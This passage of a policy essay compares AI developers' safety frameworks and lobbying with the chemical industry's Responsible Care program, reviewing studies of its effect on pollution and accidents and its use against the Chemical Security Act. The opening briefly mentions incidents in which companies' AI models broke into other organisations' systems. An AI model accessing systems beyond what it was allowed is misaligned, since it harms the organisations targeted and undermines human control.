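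Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing, citing the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The incidents partly support them, since companies with published frameworks had still let their models break into other organisations' systems. However, we know about some of these cases because the companies disclosed them.

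### Is safety advocacy regulatory capture?

Opponents of new laws often accuse the companies that ask for them of *regulatory capture*, meaning shaping rules to burden rivals. Sacks accused Anthropic of this on X in October 2025 and blamed the company for state laws that he thought were hurting startups. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made the accusation more broadly in September 2026, shortly before news broke that his agency was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. He said the easiest way for established companies to escape competition was to have Washington "build a wall and a moat" around their technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026).

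Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if SB 53 were strengthened as OpenAI requested, smaller developers would have to pay for more staff, monitoring technology and review committees, which would slow them down. The Next Web wrote that well-resourced laboratories already did everything OpenAI was asking Congress to require, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply.

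OpenAI itself had made a similar argument when it was resisting state rules, writing in August 2025, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

Both developers answer that the rules they support exempt small companies. Anthropic praised SB 53 for exempting startups, which it said were less likely to build dangerous models. Lehane wrote that federal rules should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". He also wrote that the rules should reduce the concentration of power, because those laboratories now largely set their own rules.

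SB 53 seems unlikely to keep many competitors out. A company with less than $500 million in revenue does not need to publish a framework, and its transparency report can be short even if it trains a very large model. Companies just over that threshold are the most exposed to a disadvantage, since a compliance team takes a larger share of $600 million in revenue than of $60 billion. But writing a framework and reporting on it costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

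The charge is more plausible against OpenAI's later request, because continuous monitoring during training is expensive. The company said that its improved safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. The rule would also address a danger that had just occurred at Hugging Face. Kimura accepted that it could both protect the public and give OpenAI an advantage. Any burdensome safety rule will tend to favour companies that already comply, so an advantage for OpenAI isn't evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

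There is better evidence that developers have shaped rules to be easy on themselves. Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and OpenAI's blueprint would leave the final decision to release a model with its developer. Both positions are defensible, because the science is immature and a new agency could make bad decisions. But a law can exempt every small company and still require too little of the large ones, and critics who worry only about startups will miss this problem.

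## How did the chemical industry promote Responsible Care, and did it work?

Economists have compared about ten years of conduct by companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, with that of companies that did not. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, and researchers used those reports to check whether members cleaned up faster. Nobody can yet make a similar comparison for AI safety frameworks.

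Responsible Care began in Canada, where chemical companies had a reputation problem that none could solve alone. In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed people who lived at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow in particular, but those farther away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). Running clean plants therefore did little for Dow's image if other companies had accidents, as several had, most famously at Seveso in Italy in the 1970s. In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association had written a one-page statement of good intentions called Responsible Care. Several members balked at signing it, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge would use it to decide whether they had been careful enough.

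On 3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said afterwards, "This is an industry issue." Other companies agreed, though he had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, quotes a trade magazine's report that insurers had become wary of any business connected with chemicals, even if it posed no danger to the public. The Canadian chemical association made its Responsible Care statement a condition of membership and had committees turn it into detailed codes. It hoped to win back public trust and avoid stricter regulation.

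The American industry was in similar trouble. Polls cited in King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* found that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, while the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. People told pollsters that the industry had no self-control and did not listen to the public. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (later renamed the American Chemistry Council) had about 180 members, which made most of the country's chemicals. It launched its own version of Responsible Care in 1988, and the members ratified it in October 1989.

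The public thinks better of drug companies than of chemical makers, even though drug companies also make chemicals and the side effects of their products kill many people. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, suggests this is because patients feel the benefit of a medicine themselves. Chemical makers mostly sell to other manufacturers, so people heard about leaks but rarely thought about the industry when they used the hundreds of household products that depend on it.

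### What members promised

The American program had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The principles were broad, such as making health, safety and the environment a priority in planning new products. The codes covered emergency planning and relations with neighbours, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, employees' health, transport, and product stewardship, which means helping suppliers and customers handle chemicals safely.

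The codes specified what activities companies should carry out, but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each member choose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company might have satisfied this by using less paper in its offices. Another might have spent millions redesigning a production line, and both could have reported following the code. The first version of Anthropic's RSP was more specific, with a fixed testing schedule.

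Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it. According to Nash, companies at first had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a consultant who tabulated the results knew how any particular company was doing. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the program, but it had never expelled any for this when King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

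Enforcement was gentle partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may go in punishing one another. A trade association also depends on its members' dues, and a company that resents the pressure can leave.

The Canadian association was stricter. From 1993, it made members publish their emissions. It introduced outside verification in 1994, and it asked one company to leave for not doing the required public outreach. Its members cut their total emissions, not counting carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues warn against giving Responsible Care all the credit, because government reporting rules and legal limits also pushed emissions down. But members and outside observers agreed that the program helped spread the cuts beyond a few leading companies. This is hard to test because members owned more than 90 percent of Canada's chemical manufacturing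 capacity, which left few similar companies for comparison. The best evidence therefore comes from the United States, where most chemical companies never joined.

### "Track us"

The American association spent millions of dollars advertising the program in magazines such as People and Newsweek. One advertisement asked readers to imagine that, as they drive past a chemical plant, one of their children asks what it makes and they don't know. Another described passing a tank truck with a hazard sign and wondering whether even the driver knew how dangerous the load was. Both ended with the association's name and the line "We want you to know." Member companies also gave thousands of plant tours.

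Robert Roland, a former president of the association, said the industry was not asking for the public's trust. "We are asking everyone to track us," he said, and this became the slogan "Don't trust us, track us."

The U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a campaigning organisation, took the industry at its word. Its staff and volunteers telephoned 187 members' plants in 25 states and asked seven questions about toxic chemicals and accidents. The questions included whether the plant had published its emergency plans and which chemicals that might cause cancer or birth defects its workers were exposed to. LaPlante (1998), in *Trust Us, Don't Track Us*, reported the results:

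| Response | Plants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answered all seven questions | 42 | 22% |
| Answered some | 40 | 21% |
| Could not or would not answer any | 33 | 18% |
| Callers never reached anyone who could answer | 72 | 39% |

A contact at a Georgia plant laughed at the caller's first question and said, "You're kidding, right?" A contact at a Delaware plant tracked the caller down at work and threatened to discredit him in Washington. But staff at plants in New Hampshire and Indiana were friendly and sent extra material to make sure their answers were complete.

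PIRG opposed the industry and was then campaigning for laws that would have forced companies to disclose much of the information it was asking for. It chose the members' plants with the largest toxic releases in each state, so its results do not describe the average member. Some of the questions were also hard to answer by phone. For example, callers asked for the names and quantities of every potentially cancer-causing chemical that had entered and left the plant in the past year. But they tried each plant at least three times and asked for the person the company had named as its public contact. They did not mention PIRG, because test calls had shown that the name made people less forthcoming. They also scored generously, counting a partial answer as a full one and never checking whether it was true.

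Of the plants that could be reached, 71 percent answered at least one question and 37 percent answered all of them. This is better than PIRG's headline suggests, but poor for an industry that had spent years inviting the public to ask questions. There may have been some progress since 1992, when PIRG ran a similar survey of 192 plants. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent of those plants responded, and 17 percent of those that responded answered every question. So about one in ten of all the plants surveyed in 1992 answered every question, compared with more than one in five in 1998, although the 1992 survey was harder to complete because it had nine questions.

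LaPlante also cites a survey by an international federation of chemical workers' unions, in which 35 percent of the union employees contacted had not heard of Responsible Care. The unions were not neutral either, but employees who had not heard of the program were unlikely to be helping to carry it out.

### Did members pollute less?

Toxic emissions from the American chemical industry, adjusted for how poisonous each chemical was, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Responsible Care members' emissions fell a great deal, and a member could truthfully advertise its share of the improvement. But companies outside the program were improving too, so the drop alone is not evidence that Responsible Care worked.

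King and Lenox therefore compared the two groups. They collected emissions reports from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies over those ten years. Of these companies, 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then used each plant's number of employees and line of business to estimate its expected pollution, and measured how far its actual pollution was above or below that estimate.

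Large companies and those with famous names were more likely to join Responsible Care, which makes sense if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave these companies a "smoke screen", because outsiders could not easily tell them apart from cleaner members.

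After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year on the researchers' scale, which is fairly small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.4 in companies' yearly improvement. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test, comparing companies that joined or left during the period with themselves before and after the change. Membership was still associated with slower improvement, but the result was no longer statistically significant. Few companies had switched, so this test had little data. King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that Responsible Care had made its members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

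They also found that after 1990 non-members' rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points a year, while members' rate barely changed. The program may have pushed non-members to improve by drawing critics' attention to them. Or members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, and so looked dirtier than they were.

The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger objected that King and Lenox could have misjudged the program because companies choose whether to join. If the companies that joined were those that found it hardest to cut pollution, they would have improved slowly with or without the program, making it look less effective than it was. The program would look more effective than it was if its members had already been planning to clean up.

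Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using the fact that a company enrolls all its plants at once. Suppose Dow joins Responsible Care partly because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant then joins too, although nothing about Louisiana led to the decision. The researchers could come closer to a fair experiment by studying plants that entered for reasons like this. The method, called instrumental variables, fails if the pressure in New Jersey also affects the Louisiana plant in some other way, for instance because engineers in New Jersey pass on a cleaner process.

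Their results changed between the working paper and the version they published in a journal in 2013. Both cover the years 1988 to 2001.

| | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 2,735 | 3,278 |
| Companies | 1,523 | 1,759 |
| Average effect of membership on pollution, adjusted for the plant's size | Not statistically significant; probably between a 2% cut and a 12% increase | 15.1% increase |
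| Average effect on total pollution | No evidence of a cut | 15.9% increase |
| Yearly fall in pollution at all plants | 6% | 4% |

In some versions of the working paper's analysis, plants in the program polluted 7 to 9 percent more than similar plants outside it, but the average effect could easily have been zero. In the published version, the harm is clear and large, equal to about four years of the industry's normal progress. Both results are relative to similar plants outside the program, since emissions were falling almost everywhere.

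The published estimate deserves more weight because it covers more plants and was peer-reviewed. But the estimate adjusted for size is above the range in the working paper, so the exact value seems to depend a good deal on the sample and the method. The researchers also had to use the number of employees as a stand-in for plant output, which they admit is imperfect. Every version supports the more important finding that membership did not reduce pollution on average. In the working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a significant reduction at only about 1 percent of members' plants.

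Joining an environmental program could lead a company to pollute more, probably because membership eased the pressure from neighbours, customers and officials, and companies then put less effort into cutting emissions. This would be a harmful form of symbolic adoption, because the announcement would have replaced some of the work of cutting emissions. None of these researchers measured the pressure directly, so this explanation remains a guess.

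### Accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. They counted only accidents that companies had to report to the federal workplace safety agency because at least one person died or at least three were hospitalised.

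In the raw figures, members' plants had more accidents, with 1.59 per 100 plants each year against 1.12 at other plants, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self‑regulation reduce industrial accidents?* But members' plants also differed from the others, and the companies that joined may have been those with more dangerous work. The researchers therefore looked for something that would make a company likelier to join without affecting its accident rate, and chose the share of its toxic emissions that clean-air rules already forced it to cut. A company with a high share could pledge to reduce pollution at little extra cost and get the publicity of membership. The equipment used to cut emissions burns off or absorbs fumes, so it should not affect whether a worker falls or a tank explodes.

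The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The estimate rested on just 304 accidents and was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually prefer. One of the figures also cannot be right. The researchers estimated that without the program, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants, but 6.70 accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of safety rules related to the codes. The second group is part of the first and cannot be larger. When they used a simpler method, matching members' plants with similar plants outside the program, the reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that would have prevented about $180 million a year in property damage.

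The benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar method to 1995 through 2010, they found no significant reduction in members' accidents. They thought the program might have helped only in its early years, or that other companies might have since caught up.

According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution because companies had more to gain from preventing accidents and could do it more cheaply. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, injures its staff and raises its insurance costs. Managers can often make one less likely by paying attention, and Responsible Care made them do so. Chief executives had to sign a yearly report, plants had to audit themselves, and the heads of leading companies pressed those who were falling behind at regional meetings. Workers had good reason to cooperate because they were in danger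 themselves.

Cutting pollution usually meant buying new equipment or redesigning the production process. Many of the chemicals were not regulated, so companies often saved no money by releasing less of them. The people who benefited lived outside the plants, and most would never know they had. A chief executive could sign on to Responsible Care at very little cost, but signing did not fund these changes.

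This explanation fits the evidence well, and AI developers have also been more willing to copy cheap safeguards than to accept delays. It also means that a safety program's average effect is a poor basis for judging it. A Responsible Care member could have been sincerely proud of its accident record while emitting more than it would have if it had never joined.

### Bringing in outside auditors

King and Lenox argued that a program like Responsible Care needs informed outsiders who can inspect members and impose penalties. They contrasted it with the nuclear power industry's program, which a government regulator backed. Nash and, separately, Li and colleagues describe how the American chemical association moved slowly toward such a system.

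| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Members may ask for a team of industry managers and outsiders to review their management systems |
| 1996 | The board sets a deadline of December 1999 for following all the codes, and lets one of its committees see the names of companies that are behind |
| 1998 | Members must set at least one performance goal and report on it publicly |
| 2000 | The board decides to rank members on parts of their performance, but shows the ranking only to members |
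| 2002 | The association approves compulsory certification by independent auditors |
| 2005 | The requirement takes effect, with the first round due by the end of 2007 and a renewal every three years |

Starting in 1994, review teams checked that a company had, for example, a written plan for dealing with a chemical spill on the road, but they did not assess whether the plan would work. Some companies reportedly resigned from the association after it began contacting those that were behind, so even mild pressure had some effect.

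Certification was a more serious reform, but Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that it had no statistically discernible effect on members' emissions. Their paper, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. Li and colleagues had earlier written that certification seemed to be reducing pollution, but they relied on a draft of this research, and the published results did not support that claim.

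Certification does not seem to have prevented accidents either. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant change that they could attribute to certification. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. An improvement in emissions would be harder to miss, because plants report them every year.

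The results may have been disappointing because auditors certified companies' management practices rather than their performance. An auditor could confirm that a plant had a waste reduction plan even if the plan's goals were easy and the plant produced no less waste. These studies therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if auditors checked performance, or if a company that failed lost something valuable. AI developers that hire outside evaluators also have to choose whether to have them check practices or results.

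### Investors and the public

Responsible Care did better at protecting the industry's reputation, at least among investors. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents that killed or injured someone at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days, compared with what would be expected from the wider market's movements.

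Before Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company reduced its competitors' value by about 0.3 percent on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average loss was about 1.1 percent, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. After the program began, the loss was negligible.

The improvement came mainly because accidents at members' plants did less harm to the rest of the industry than before. But members' shares were no better protected than non-members' when another company had an accident, so companies that stayed out got much of the benefit. Barnett and King compare members to the neighbours in Robert Frost's poem "Mending Wall", who meet each spring to repair the wall between their properties. In their reading, each member was containing the effects of its own accidents rather than protecting itself from other companies'. They could not fully explain why companies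 kept doing this when they could have left the work to others.

Barnett and King tested whether investors had calmed down as memories of Bhopal faded, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change. The government also tightened its rules on chemical process safety in 1992, which may have reassured people. But those rules covered non-members too, so they do not easily account for the difference between accidents at members' plants and accidents elsewhere.

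Barnett and King think the program worked through openness. They quote a city manager who had toured a local Exxon plant and no longer had his earlier fears. He still expected something to go wrong one day, but he cared most that the company had been honest. If many officials felt the same, an accident would be less likely to prompt demands for new restrictions on the whole industry, and investors would have less to worry about. Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so their explanation is an inference from share prices and from what people said at the time.

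On this view, earlier researchers were wrong to call Responsible Care a failure just because members did not improve faster. Its function was to reduce the risk that people would punish the industry, and it could do this whether or not the plants became cleaner. That is a fair account of how members benefited, but it does not show that the program helped people living downwind of the plants. Investors may have been right to stay calm, since members may have been having fewer accidents in those years, but members' emissions gave them much less reason to.

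It is less clear whether the American public came to trust the industry again, because these economists measured emissions, accidents and share prices, not opinions. The poll that found only 14 percent of Americans favourable dates from 1990, too soon after the launch to count against the program. LaPlante cites a poll of 800 people that the association carried out in the mid-1990s, in which 93 percent supported public access to information about pollution. This suggests that years of advertising had not persuaded people to do without that information, though they might want it even from an industry they trusted.

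According to Li and colleagues, the association had recognised by 2002 that government regulation had caught up with Responsible Care's requirements. Outside groups had stopped supporting the program, and some member companies had begun trying to set themselves apart from it.

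## How did the chemical industry use Responsible Care against legislation?

In a dispute that ran from the 1980s into the 1990s, the American chemical association lobbied against laws that would have made its members easier to track, even though its advertising invited the public to track them. There is little evidence that it cited Responsible Care as a reason to reject those laws. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, it did use the program as an argument against legislation, telling senators that a new Responsible Care code would protect chemical plants better than a federal law.

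### The right to know

A year after Bhopal, legislators in 35 states were considering 100 bills to give people information about toxic chemicals (PBS, *Trade Secrets*). Congress was working on a national law, and in December 1985 the House voted 212 to 211 to make businesses report routine emissions that posed long-term health risks (Los Angeles Times, *The House*). Some in the industry objected to the cost. In June 1985, Eugene Humphrey, speaking for a trade group of smaller chemical makers, had told senators that the benefits would "not significantly improve the protection of human health" (quoted by the Cry Wolf Project).

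The position of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) is less clear. LaPlante writes that it opposed the law, but the association's mid-1990s fact sheet, *Industry Questions Inventory Changes*, says that it supported the public register of emissions that the law created. In the association's minutes, *CMA Executive Committee Meeting* (1986), one executive expresses concern about the Senate's right-to-know provisions. All three sources are consistent with the association first resisting the law and later accepting it.

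Economists later used emissions data from the register, called the Toxics Release Inventory, to judge Responsible Care. The register also seems to have changed companies' behaviour. According to PBS, the companies whose share prices fell most after the reports came out spent the most on cleaning up. A Dow executive told a newspaper that "mandatory disclosure has done more than all other legislation put together" to get companies to reduce emissions.

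The minutes of the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Executive Committee Meeting* (1992) include a budget of $34.3 million for the coming year, with $10 million for Responsible Care's public outreach. Members paid for the outreach through a compulsory charge on their chemical sales. At the same meeting Robert Roland, then the association's president, led a discussion of how Responsible Care related to lobbying and of the effort to keep the association's programs consistent. The executives apparently saw that Responsible Care and lobbying could conflict, but the minutes do not record what they concluded.

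The association held 900,000 safety data sheets, which describe a chemical's health effects and how to handle it, for emergency crews. Its staff proposed letting anyone request one by telephone, though only for companies that agreed to take part. The proposal listed several benefits to the industry, including that the service would help to "portray the chemical industry as open and cooperative" and let companies oversee how the information reached the public. When the executives considered the proposal, they discussed the government mandates that might follow without it. The service would have helped workers find out what was in a drum, and it might also have made legislation less likely.

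Meanwhile, the association raised money to fight ballot measures. One of its documents, which PBS cites, estimated the cost at $25 million to $70 million. The association drew on the fund five times from 1989, including to fight a right-to-know measure in Ohio in 1992.

In November 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved to add 286 chemicals to the inventory, nearly doubling it. The following March, the Chemical Manufacturers Association urged members to use inventory figures to publicise the fall in their emissions. "If possible, refer to Responsible Care," it advised in *Responsible Care Communication* (1995). That year, at the industry's urging, the House passed a bill that would have given the EPA six months to prove that each added chemical caused significant harm or else drop it from the list. The EPA would have struggled to prove this without knowing how much of each chemical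 companies released, which is the information the inventory collected. The bill did not become law. While using the compulsory inventory to promote its voluntary program, the association also tried to keep the inventory small by suing over 152 of the chemicals, by LaPlante's count. It lost on appeal in August 1997, according to PBS.

The longest argument was over reporting chemical use. The inventory covered chemicals that left a plant as waste or pollution, but not those that came in or went out in products. *Toxic Substances* (1997), from GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reports that in October 1996 the EPA was considering whether to require those figures too. Industry groups had strongly opposed the idea at a public meeting two years earlier, according to MapCruzin's *RTK or Left-To-Wonder?*.

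The association had serious arguments against the EPA's proposal to collect data on chemical use. It pointed out in a fact sheet that a company can use a lot of a chemical without exposing anyone to it, citing a member that released five pounds of lead a year but recycled 690,000 pounds. It argued that judging companies by use might discourage recycling, and that competitors might learn trade secrets from the figures. It also thought the existing inventory cost six times what the EPA had estimated. But the association had imagined, in one of its own advertisements, a driver wondering what was in a passing tank truck, and people would have learned more about that from the data the EPA wanted than from a list of emissions.

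Massachusetts already required such reports. Its environment department found that companies cut their use of toxic chemicals by 20 percent and their hazardous waste by 30 percent between 1990 and 1995, according to LaPlante. Without a comparison with other states, it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the law, but the figures suggest that the law was workable for companies. The EPA never made the proposal a national rule.

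The association's fact sheet argues only that voluntary efforts work best when companies choose their own goals, and it does not mention Responsible Care. The program may still have helped the industry by making it look open. The industry was also promoting state laws that let companies keep their own environmental audits secret, according to another page of PBS's *Trade Secrets*. At least 25 states passed such laws. Supporters hoped that companies would look harder for violations if finding one did not lead to a fine, but a 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no difference in how many companies disclosed violations.

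### The Chemical Security Act

Senator Jon Corzine, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Chemical Security Act on 31 October 2001. In *Chemical Plant Security*, a Senate speech, Corzine (2003) cited EPA figures indicating that a release from any of 123 plants could expose more than a million people. The figures count everyone living within reach of the worst possible release. They are not estimates of deaths, since a gas cloud does not blow in every direction at once.

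Common Cause, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, set out the bill's terms in its report *Chemical Reaction* (2003). The EPA would have had a year to designate high-priority chemicals. Companies would have had to assess how vulnerable their plants were, identify what a release could do, and write a plan to prevent and respond to releases. They could have been fined up to $25,000 a day for each violation.

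In some cases the bill would also have made companies change how they operated by removing hazards instead of guarding them, which engineers call *inherently safer technology*. Washington's Blue Plains sewage plant had just done this. Workers took away 900 tons of liquid chlorine and sulphur dioxide at night and under guard, and the plant sped up its switch from chlorine gas to bleach, leaving much less for a terrorist to release. Chemical manufacturers had more to fear from this part of the bill than from any rule about fences, because it could have let officials question what they made and how.

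Fred Webber, Roland's successor at the association (by then the American Chemistry Council), testified two weeks after Corzine introduced the bill. His written statement, in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Chemical Security Act, S. 1602* (2003), presented Responsible Care as part of a "culture of safety" that had evolved into a culture of security. He described its six codes at length, though none dealt specifically with terrorism. The security guidelines for plants that the association had published that October, after about a year of work, were more relevant.

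Webber supported the bill's goal but asked Congress to build on existing programs and "avoid reinventing any wheels". He wanted the Justice Department to finish a study of the industry's weaknesses first, and said the bill seemed to "prescribe a cure before any diagnosis has been made". His argument was weaker because the study was not close to completion. Congress had ordered it in 1999, and the department missed another deadline in August 2002.

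Other witnesses doubted that companies would remove hazards voluntarily. Paul Orum of the Working Group on Community Right-to-Know said his group had contacted more than 350 plants and companies and found only four with measurable goals and dates for reducing the dangers they posed to their neighbours. Rena Steinzor of the Natural Resources Defense Council pointed to a plant in Institute, West Virginia, built as a twin of the one in Bhopal. It still stored a tank of the gas that had leaked at Bhopal 17 years earlier, although other companies had found ways to avoid keeping so much of it.

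New Jersey's environment commissioner, Robert Shinn, offered evidence that a rule could work. His state regulated any water treatment plant that kept more than 500 pounds of chlorine. In less than three years, 375 plants had reduced their stocks enough to be exempt, and 100 had stopped using chlorine. However, water plants have an easy substitute for chlorine, unlike factories that make it.

### Writing a code while the bill was pending

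The association's board began work on a new Responsible Care Security Code in January 2002, less than three months after Corzine introduced his bill. The board adopted the code about a month before the committee voted.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | The association publishes security guidelines; Corzine introduces his bill |
| January 2002 | The association's board starts work on the Security Code |
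| June 2002 | The board adopts the code, and members finish ranking their sites by risk |
| 25 July 2002 | The Senate committee approves the bill unanimously |
| August 2002 | Trade associations campaign against the bill |
| 10 September 2002 | Six Republicans on the committee announce that they oppose the bill as it stands |
| November 2002 | Congress passes a homeland security law without the bill |

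Martin Durbin, who ran the association's security work, gave its account of the code in *Chemical Facility Security* (Durbin, 2005). He testified that the board was meeting on the day of the attacks and that its reaction was "swift and decisive". The association had started on the earlier guidelines before the attacks and before anyone had proposed the bill, which supports his account. But a compulsory code was also much more useful than guidelines for arguing against a law. The dates are consistent with both concern for security and opposition to a law, and the board may well have had both motives.

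The code required each member to sort its sites into four tiers of risk, assess their weaknesses using recognised methods, and improve security in proportion to the danger. The methods came from Sandia National Laboratories (a government research centre) and an institute of chemical engineers. Someone local people would trust, such as a fire or police officer, then had to confirm that the company had made the physical improvements. The code also covered computer systems and the transport of chemicals.

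Responsible Care let each company choose its own improvements. Members had to take inherently safer methods "into account" but did not have to adopt them, even where they were practical and affordable. Andress (2005), testifying for the campaign group Environmental Defense, called the guidelines vague and said the association had not set suitable qualifications for the people who verified the work. She said a police officer could confirm that a company had built a fence, but probably could not judge whether the plant needed the chemical behind it. She added that nobody collected enough information to check whether all members were complying.

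She quoted Sal DePasquale, who had worked for the manufacturer Georgia-Pacific and helped develop the association's program. He called it a "smoke and mirrors exercise" that did not require companies to do anything about the weaknesses they found. If Durbin described the code correctly, it did require improvements, so DePasquale was partly wrong. But he also complained that it set no minimum standard of defence, and Durbin's description includes none.

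Supporters of the bill also pointed out that the code covered only about 1,000 of the 15,000 sites that concerned them. It did not apply to water plants or fertiliser warehouses whose owners had never joined the association.

### The campaign against the bill

The 19-member committee approved the bill unanimously despite some disagreement. Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, had drafted an amendment to exempt companies from many federal rules if they followed the industry's security guidelines. He withdrew it and voted for the bill on the understanding that its sponsors would negotiate before taking it further, according to *Chemical Reaction*. Corzine had already softened the bill so that only high-risk plants would face its strictest standards.

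When Congress left for its summer recess, more than two dozen trade associations, led by the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute, began calling and writing to senators. The council said the new code would produce tighter security than the bill. Business groups argued in advertisements and newspaper articles that voluntary measures would work better than compulsory ones and take effect sooner.

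The claim about speed was strong, because members had ranked their sites before the EPA could have written any rules. The claim about tighter security was much weaker. The association had adopted the code only in June, so there were no results to compare. The bill also could have required safer processes, while the code only asked companies to consider them.

The campaigners also objected to government "micromanagement" of chemical processes and wanted the proposed Department of Homeland Security, not the EPA, to oversee plants. The National Propane Gas Association called the bill "Stalinesque". Environmental groups replied that the EPA already had the expertise and that the new department did not yet exist.

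On 10 September, Inhofe and five other Republicans on the committee wrote to their colleagues that the bill "misses the mark". They complained, among other things, that it gave companies that had acted early no assurance of escaping penalties. Senator George Allen of Virginia wrote separately that the bill "may not adequately build on" the industry's efforts, and Richard Shelby of Alabama feared that it might call companies' "proactive steps" into question.

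### Did the code change any votes?

These letters are the best evidence that the voluntary program influenced senators. Six members of a committee that had just approved the bill unanimously now opposed it as written, and they cited the industry's own security work among their reasons, as did Allen and Shelby. But politicians often give a respectable reason for a position they hold on other grounds. The senators also had doubts about public access to information on vulnerable plants, and several had been uneasy about federal power over manufacturing since the first hearing.

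Common Cause emphasized that the association and its members had given more than $50 million to federal candidates and parties since 1995, and that the eight senators who wrote letters had received about $859,000 of it. The $50 million figure overstates what the industry spent on this cause, because it includes donations from companies such as General Electric and Eli Lilly that wanted many other things from Congress. Donations also did not predict who would object. John Warner of Virginia had received more than anyone else on the committee but did not sign the Republicans' letter.

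The full Senate never voted on the bill, so nobody can count how many votes the code changed. Corzine had hoped to attach his bill to the law creating the homeland security department, but it was one of roughly 300 proposed amendments. The Democrats' version of that law stalled in a dispute over workers' rights. After the November elections the House passed its own version and went home, and almost any change by the Senate would have delayed the law into the next year. Corzine told the Senate a year later that lobbying had killed his bill. The trade magazine Chemical Week also credited the lobbyists, calling the outcome a major victory for them. They had certainly made the bill controversial, which was enough to defeat it in a crowded session, but it might have failed even without them.

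The industry had similar success with the Bush administration. The EPA had been considering security rules under the Clean Air Act, and its head, Christine Todd Whitman, favoured regulation. In October 2002 she confirmed that the administration had dropped the plan because of doubts about the agency's legal authority. The code had evidently not convinced all officials. In internal documents obtained by The Washington Post, some had questioned whether the industry could secure its plants without federal oversight.

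### Asking for a law, with credit

Inhofe proposed his own bill in 2003. It would have required companies to send security plans to the Department of Homeland Security but, as Corzine read it, would not have required the department to review them. The department could also have waived its standards for plants in a "substantially equivalent" industry program. Corzine warned that officials could use this clause to approve the association's code as it stood and return the country to a voluntary system. Inhofe's bill did not become law either.

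By July 2005 the association was asking for federal legislation. Durbin told senators that members had spent more than $2 billion on security since the attacks and had assessed all 2,040 of their facilities. But a government official had estimated that about 20 percent of high-risk facilities, in the association or outside it, had not taken comparable steps. Members were paying for precautions that some competitors avoided, and an attack on a careless company would have hurt them all. The association also preferred one national program to separate state laws, which Maryland and New York had already passed.

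Durbin wanted the Department of Homeland Security to set standards, inspect plants and punish violations. He also wanted the department to give members credit for work they had done under the code, as the Coast Guard already did for plants in ports. He insisted that members were not asking for "anything less stringent than everybody else". OpenAI made a comparable request for credit to California in 2025.

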